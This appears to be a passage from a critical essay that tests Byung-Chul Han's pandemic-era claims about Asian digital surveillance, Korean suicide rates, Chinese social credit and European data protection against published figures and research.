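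Kugelmann is more sympathetic. He first took the passages on the pandemic as a rant against sensible precautions, but came to terms with them by reading them as an attack on the worship of bare life. He still objects that Han confuses physical distance with indifference. Whether distancing makes people less empathetic is an empirical question, and he cites research that found distancing to be a sign of empathy.

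Kugelmann's history of complaints about people's aversion to pain weakens Han's argument more than Kugelmann acknowledges. Tocqueville remarked on the American taste for physical comfort in the 1830s, the neurologist Weir Mitchell thought in 1892 that sensitivity to pain was increasing, and the Dutch physiologist F. J. J. Buytendijk was writing about algophobia, the fear of pain, in 1943. Kugelmann takes this history as support for Han, but it could equally mean that critics in every generation find their contemporaries soft. In either case, neoliberalism can't have produced a fear that people described in 1943.

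In *The Hermeneutics of Pain*, published in the Indian Journal of Medical Ethics, Menon (2023) complains that Han blames mental illness on social structures with little or no reference to clinical research. He also says that Han cannot account for hybrid societies, where disciplinary structures absorb the ideal of achievement. Korea looks like such a society. Han describes it as a disciplinary society in spring 2020, and a year later he blames its suicides on the achievement society.

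Ny Tid warns that Han's distaste for consumer society brings him close to reactionary politics, and that right-wing populists use similar rhetoric. Omolesky's essay gives this some support by placing Han alongside James Burnham, who saw liberalism as the ideology of Western suicide. Menon also sees a conservative strain, though he finds the book closer in spirit to Badiou than to Jünger. Han wants conflict and revolution, which few conservatives would welcome. But he is vague about what should replace the survival society, so readers can easily supply their own answer. Sisto worries, more practically, that a book that keeps praising the purifying effect of pain gives no clear reason to accept a painkiller after having a tooth pulled.

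### The masked priest

Han had argued for masks in March, but in the book he complains that priests wear them and keep their distance, and that they "sacrifice faith entirely to survival".

The two positions are not strictly contradictory. Han could say that the essay was about how to stop a virus and the book is about what people lose by thinking of nothing else. He had also called the panic disproportionate in March, so the later theme was already there. But the book treats masks as a symptom, which is hard to explain. The countries he admired had kept shops and restaurants open while people covered their faces, and a priest in a mask can hold a service that might otherwise have to be canceled. If Han wanted to save communal life from the virus, masks were the best means he had found.

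### The tiredness virus

Han wrote about the pandemic again in El País on 21 March 2021. The Nation published the English version, *The Tiredness Virus*, on 12 April. Han argues that lockdown has brought tiredness and depression instead of leisure. People sit alone in front of screens, stare at their own faces in Zoom meetings and miss the rituals that used to turn their attention away from themselves. He concedes Žižek's point that *The Burnout Society* is mainly about the West and not about Chinese factory workers, but adds that social media is spreading the same way of life everywhere.

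The essay is milder than the book. Han says that reason forbids sacrificing "all aspects of life", which hardly anyone would dispute. He describes going to midnight mass at Christmas, where he was glad to be in church but missed the incense and found a bottle of disinfectant beside the empty holy-water basin. He even calls the virus a possible turning point and a sign that people must change their lives. This is closer to Žižek's position than anything Han wrote in March 2020, although he still leaves it to people, rather than the virus, to make the change.

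His most specific evidence comes from Korea. He writes that several thousand people there kill themselves every year, that only 1,700 have died of Covid-19, and that the suicide rate "has risen rapidly" since the pandemic began. Retamal (2021) quotes a stronger claim from the El País version, that the rate had shot up dizzyingly.

Asia Economy's *Impact of Population Aging Greater Than COVID-19* reports Statistics Korea figures showing that suicides fell from 13,799 in 2019 to 13,195 in 2020, and the rate from 26.9 to 25.7 per 100,000 people. Lee notes in *13,195 People Died by Suicide Last Year... OECD No.1* that the number rose slightly in February, June and August and fell in most other months. The agency published these figures after Han's essay, so he could not have known the annual total, but he stated as fact that suicides had risen.

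He may have had reports about young people in mind. Kim (2022), in *South Korea's young suicides rise despite overall drop*, reports that suicides among women and people under 30 did increase in 2020. Those increases would have supported a narrower claim about who suffered most. Suicide is also an imperfect measure of depression, which can become more common without a rise in suicides.

Han's comparison with Covid-19 holds up better, and he understates it. *Cause-specific mortality in Korea during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 950 deaths from the disease in 2020, so about fourteen times as many people died by suicide. But Covid deaths were low partly because Koreans had taken the precautions he admired in March, so the comparison can't show that they worried too much about the virus. He is also wrong that Korea had done nothing significant about suicide. It passed a prevention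 law in 2011, when the rate was 31.7, and by 2017 the rate had fallen to 24.3.

Suicides rose by only 1.2 percent in 2021, to 13,352, according to Asia News Network's *Cancer and suicide among leading causes of death for Koreans*. They rose steeply in 2023, as the country's emergency was ending. Asia Economy's *Last Year, Deaths Decreased by 5.5%... Suicide Rate Increases Again After 2 Years* puts that year's total at 13,978, up 8.3 percent, and the rate at 27.3.

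## How the picture of Asian surveillance has held up

The Berlin Koreanist Eun-Jeung Lee (2021), in *South Korean Response to COVID-19 and Epidemic Orientalism in Germany*, explains Korea's results by its preparation after an earlier epidemic, not by Confucianism. In 2015 an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadlier coronavirus disease, caught Korea unprepared and killed 38 people. Afterwards, Lee writes, the disease control agency revised its emergency plans, the government prepared the laws it would need, and health workers trained for the next outbreak, all in cooperation with the WHO. In 2020 the agency repeated almost daily that it was basically following WHO guidelines, but German commentators preferred to credit Korean culture.

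Lee calls this "epidemic orientalism", by which she means explaining Asian epidemic control by supposed Asian submissiveness. She remembers the same kind of explanation from the 1990s, when Western commentators attributed the growth of Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore to "Asian values" such as discipline and collectivism. She thinks the explanation also gave Europeans an excuse, since nobody could blame a free country for failing if Korea succeeded only because its culture lets the state ignore privacy.

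She refers only to "German media, politicians, and intellectuals" and does not name Han, but the argument she describes is very close to his. The main difference is that her commentators end up feeling superior, while Han says that Europe is failing.

Lee goes a little too far the other way. The WHO gave its advice to Italy and Germany too, and nearly all Koreans wore masks in the street in March 2020, when the WHO was not recommending them for healthy people. Recent experience seems a better explanation than the manuals. The journalist Ilaria Maria Sala, quoted in Berrini's *Pandemia e modello asiatico* (2020), sees no need to bring in Confucius and points to what these countries had been through. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had all suffered from SARS in 2003.

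Kleine, in *Has Confucius won the Corona war?*, is more open to cultural explanations. He cites the commentator Nathan Park, who credits Korea's success to competent leaders and calls the meek, compliant Asian a racist fantasy. Kleine replies that this doesn't explain why Korean leaders could order tracing and quarantine checks that Western governments did not dare consider. His point is fair, though much of the explanation is that Korea had passed the necessary laws five years earlier because of MERS. Kleine also suggests that such stereotypes can come true, because Europeans who believe that only obedient people can control an epidemic may not try very hard themselves.

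Sun's *國家能力與合法性* ("State capacity and legitimacy", 2021), a comparative study in Chinese, looks at the countries that had done best by August 2020. Sun concludes that culture, type of regime and state capacity don't sufficiently explain the differences, and that success depended on whether a government recognized both the danger and its own limits early and chose a method it could carry out. Strong, secure states could be slow to do this, which is how Sun explains why most rich Western countries did poorly.

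Han was explaining things by regional character before the pandemic. Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026), in *For Another Buddhism, Against Byung-Chul Han*, finds this habit in Han's book on Zen, first published in German in 2002. Han attributes Zen's focus on this world to a "Chinese, or Far Eastern, character" and largely leaves out the centuries of translation and dispute that turned Indian Buddhism into Zen. In the pandemic essay, he similarly appeals to a Confucian mentality where one would expect some account of laws and earlier epidemics.

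### How Korea traced infections

The legal basis was the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act, which parliament amended in 2015 because of MERS. It lets health authorities demand personal data about infected people, and about people they suspect of being infected, without a court order. Tracing then went roughly like this:

1. Investigators interviewed the patient about where he had been and whom he had met.
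2. They checked and completed his account with phone locations, card payments, travel records and camera footage. Phone companies supplied the location data through the police.
3. Officials told close contacts to quarantine for 14 days and checked on them by phone or with an app.
4. Local governments sent text alerts to residents and published the patient's movements online, without his name.

Investigators and the officials who handled their requests could see identifiable data, while everyone could see patients' published itineraries, which could themselves be embarrassing. The anthropologist George Baca, who was living in Busan, describes in *Eastern surveillance, Western malaise, and South Korea's COVID-19 response* (2020) how his phone beeped continually with news of local patients. Some messages mentioned visits to "love motels" or risqué bars, and people speculated about who the patients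 were.

Han therefore had the main facts about Korea right, including the exposure of affairs, but he made the system sound more automatic than it was. He wrote of "trackers" who do nothing but watch video, whereas the investigators started with an interview. The warning app he describes resembles Corona 100m, which a private developer built from published data. The government's platform for quickly combining phone and card data went into service on 26 March 2020, four days after El País printed his essay. Korea's first wave had already peaked by then, and investigators had still been requesting much of the data by hand.

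Tracing the largest outbreak of that wave, in the Shincheonji church in Daegu, also relied on older methods. According to Baca, the authorities raided the church's headquarters and recovered information that let them trace more than 200,000 members. Church members at one point made up over 60 percent of the country's cases. Digital tracking also depended on testing, since a state can do little with a map of people's movements if it doesn't know who is infected. By mid-March, Korea was testing more than 20,000 people a day.

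Baca finds the surveillance frightening and does not accuse Han of exaggerating it. He criticizes Han by name, objecting that writers like him talk about Confucianism when they should be asking who gains power and money from the data. He argues that the Korean elite used Confucian ideals to win trust and presented big data as the key to defending the nation, which extended the power of the state and its technology companies. His account conflicts with that of Eun-Jeung Lee, who describes sensible public health work. The 2015 law supports both descriptions, since officials prepared carefully for the next epidemic and gave themselves very wide powers in doing so.

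### Did nobody object?

Han's claim that Asia has practically no critical awareness of digital surveillance was wrong about Korea when he made it. On 9 March 2020 the chair of the National Human Rights Commission warned that authorities were publishing more about patients than they needed to. Five days later, the disease control agency told local governments to stop publishing patients' detailed home addresses and workplaces. In September parliament barred them from publishing a patient's sex, age and other details unrelated to infection.

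In May 2020, a man tested positive after visiting nightclubs in Itaewon, a district of Seoul. A newspaper reported that one of them was a gay club, and abuse of gay men followed. Many people who had been there had good reason to fear that a test might reveal their sexuality to their families or employers, so the city offered anonymous tests. The authorities also obtained the details of about 10,000 people whose phones had been near the clubs, most of whom had never met the infected man.

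One of the people whose data the state had collected challenged the collection in the Constitutional Court, with support from civil liberties groups. In April 2024 the court upheld the provision that allowed it. Han could cite the ruling as support, but the lawsuit is the kind of objection he said nobody raised.

Han's claims about public opinion are better supported. In a Seoul National University survey of March 2020, more than three quarters of respondents said they would give up some privacy to help prevent an epidemic. Yeran Kim (2021), in *Bio or Zoe?*, describes the Korean approach as combining relative freedom in the physical world with stronger surveillance of data.

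Koreans accepted the publication of patients' movements partly because they did not trust the state to tell them the truth otherwise, so obedience is a poor name for this willingness to share data. During MERS, the government at first refused to say which hospitals had cases. The public was furious, and that anger led to the rule that officials must publish patients' movements. In the winter of 2016–17, millions of Koreans had also demonstrated until their president lost her office, which is hard to reconcile with Han's "authoritarian mentality".

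Baca thinks fear of appearing in the alerts, or of seeming to break the rules, also contributed to mask-wearing. If so, Korea's masks and its surveillance were partly linked.

### Taiwan, Singapore and Japan

Taiwan fits Han's description of linked data better than Korea does. In January 2020, it connected its health insurance database to immigration records so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently come from a risky area. It tracked the phones of people in home quarantine through nearby masts, and if a phone moved away or went dead, it sent someone to check. The mass text messages went to a narrower group than Han said. In February, for example, the authorities texted about 627,000 people who might have crossed paths with passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess, rather than the whole population.

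Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister during the pandemic, rejects the idea that the Taiwanese did well because they were "Confucian collectivists". Tang says that the government treated citizens as participants and potential fellow epidemiologists, and that Confucianism never set out to make everyone a scholar. A minister can be expected to describe the government's work this way, but Taiwan's check-in system gives the description some support. Under the system, which was adopted in 2021 and developed with help from volunteer programmers, people scanned a code at a shop door and sent a free text. The phone company kept the record for 28 days, and the shop never saw it.

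A judge then revealed that police had tried to use these messages in a criminal investigation, which caused a public row. German police did much the same in Mainz later that year with data from Luca, a private check-in app. Taiwanese activists had been contesting the use of health insurance data for research since 2012, and in 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled that people must be able to opt out. In Singapore, the government admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain data from its tracing app. After an outcry, it passed a law limiting this to serious crimes.

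Japan is the most awkward case for Han, who lists it among the countries intoxicated by digital technology. Its local health centers traced contacts largely by telephone and interview, and often sent their reports by fax. The government eventually released a tracing app, but the Android version failed to deliver warnings for about four months. Big data can't have been what kept deaths low in Japan in 2020. The country had recorded only about 3,500 deaths from Covid-19 by the end of that year, while Germany, with two thirds of Japan's population, had recorded more than 30,000.

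### China's scores, codes and protests

Han describes social credit as a single system that scores every citizen on everything. No such system existed in 2020, and none has appeared since. "Social credit" was an umbrella term for several programs, many of them aimed at companies. Courts kept a national blacklist of people who had failed to pay court judgments, which could stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some towns, such as Rongcheng in Shandong, gave residents points for good conduct and deducted them for offenses. Ant, the payments company, ran a commercial score for its own customers. Han seems to have combined these programs and added some rumors.

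Han was right about how Chinese people felt about social credit systems. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 internet users in China in 2018, and 80 percent approved of the systems. But respondents in an authoritarian state may be careful about how they answer, and few of those who lived in a town with a government pilot knew about it.

Han's description of China's epidemic control is weaker. He doesn't mention the lockdown of Wuhan, which began on 23 January 2020 and kept millions of people at home for two and a half months. Elsewhere, neighborhood committees stood at the gates of housing estates and wrote down who went in and out. The "digital investigation teams" he places in Wuhan may be a distorted version of the more than 1,800 teams of epidemiologists that a WHO mission reported there. China relied on an enormous amount of human labor, as well as data, to control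 the virus.

Han also misses the health code, the digital tool that mattered most. The city of Hangzhou introduced it in February 2020 as a colored square on the phone that showed whether its owner could enter a shop or take the subway. Green allowed entry, while yellow and red meant quarantine. The codes soon spread across China. People often could not find out why theirs had changed color, or how to get it changed back.

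An incident in Henan province in June 2022 supported Han's fears much better than anything in his essay. Customers of several rural banks, who could no longer withdraw their savings, planned to protest in the provincial capital. Their health codes turned red, though they had no connection to any infection. An official investigation found that local officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors to stop them from protesting. The misuse caused such anger online that the authorities punished five of the officials.

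Not all of them had accepted it in 2020, either. China Heritage's *Seeds of Fire* quotes the Tsinghua sociologist Guo Yuhua, who said that March that the Chinese system treated people as objects to manage and control. She called it "no less deadly than the coronavirus itself". Jinyan Zeng (2020) also published a critique of Han's "digital biopolitics" in the Chinese-language journal Reflexion. Zeng knew the subject first-hand because police had kept her under house arrest in Beijing in the 2000s. From Berlin, Han could not see much resistance, but that is weak evidence that people consented, because China censors criticism and jails critics.

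In November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many in China believed that epidemic barriers had kept them from escaping. Crowds protested in several cities and on university campuses, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Within two weeks the government had dropped most of its controls, though the spread of the virus and the state of the economy were also pushing it to do so. *Biopolitical Binaries (or How Not to Read the Chinese Protests)*, published in Made in China Journal, describes how Western opponents of masks and vaccines claimed the protesters as allies. But people can object to barriers around their apartment buildings without objecting to masks or vaccines.

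### Data protection in Europe

Han argued that data protection made a digital fight against the virus impossible in Europe. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows the processing of health data for public health reasons, including serious cross-border threats, provided that the law contains safeguards. Its preamble mentions the monitoring of epidemics. Three days before Han's essay appeared, the board of European data protection authorities said that the rules did not hinder measures against the pandemic.

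The law did rule out some of Korea's measures. Publishing a patient's movements in detail would probably have failed the GDPR's requirement that authorities use no more data than they need. Norway withdrew its first tracing app in June 2020 after the data protection authority objected to its collection of everyone's locations. Political resistance also mattered. The week Han's essay appeared, the German health minister dropped a plan to find contacts through phone location data because critics objected. *Data Surveillance as an Ideological Priority?* (Ahmad, Xu and Liu, 2021) also describes a real difference in priorities, with parts of East Asia putting data surveillance first and England putting privacy first. Han was therefore right that Europeans would not copy Korea, but wrong to conclude that they could not use digital measures at all.

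Germany released its Corona-Warn-App in June 2020, and England and Wales followed with their own app in September. Both apps used Bluetooth to exchange random codes between phones that came close to each other. If one owner later tested positive and agreed to report it, the other phones checked the codes they had stored and warned their owners if they found a match. Singapore had pioneered Bluetooth tracing in March, and Europe adopted the idea but changed the design so that no authority learned who had met whom.

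A study in Nature estimated that the English and Welsh app prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections from October to December 2020, when about 28 percent of the population used it regularly. The lower figure comes from a model of how many warned people were infected and stayed at home, and the higher one from a comparison of areas with more and fewer users. Germany has no equally clear estimate, partly because researchers have little to count when an app keeps its data on people's phones. Even if the higher British estimate is right, the winter was still terrible, but the app clearly had some effect without telling the state where anyone had been.

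The French philosopher Gilles Lipovetsky had a simpler objection to Han's explanation. When Pita asked him about it in spring 2020 (*Los medios deberían reducir la dimensión emocional de la información del coronavirus*), he replied that he had nothing against using big data in an epidemic, but that Europe was debating it while it lacked masks, protective equipment and test kits. European governments had known about the virus since January and had not prepared, although no privacy law had stopped them from buying masks.

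### Tracing, masks and borders

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of digital tracing in Korea or Taiwan from that of masks, tests and quarantine, because those countries used them all at once. The best evidence on tracing comes from England, where a spreadsheet error in autumn 2020 kept nearly 16,000 positive cases from reaching the contact tracers on time, although the patients themselves got their results. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas with many missing cases to areas with few and linked the delay to more than 125,000 additional infections. Han was right that finding contacts quickly saves lives, but it doesn't require a surveillance state, since the English tracers worked mostly by telephone.

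A large randomized trial in rural Bangladesh tested the effect of giving out masks and encouraging people to wear them. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. The effect may well have been larger in Korea, where nearly everyone wore a mask, but the trial can't show by how much.

Tracing also had limits. When the far more contagious Omicron variant arrived in early 2022, Korea gave up most of its detailed tracing, and on one day in March it reported over 600,000 new cases. But the earlier measures had delayed mass infection until most Koreans were vaccinated. Hong Kong had also gained time, but it left many of its oldest residents unvaccinated and suffered one of the worst death rates of the pandemic.

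Han was most clearly wrong about borders, which he thought Europe was closing pointlessly. Taiwan, his best example, had barred visitors from China in early February and nearly all other foreigners on 19 March, three days before his essay. *Confucio e Coronavirus* (2020), a Brazilian press report from early April, describes Beijing tightening its border controls and Korea making foreign arrivals spend 14 days in government facilities. Closing borders helps most when there is little virus inside them. It could do much less for Italy or Spain in mid-March, when the virus was already spreading widely there, but it was part of the reason Taiwan had only the 108 cases Han cited.
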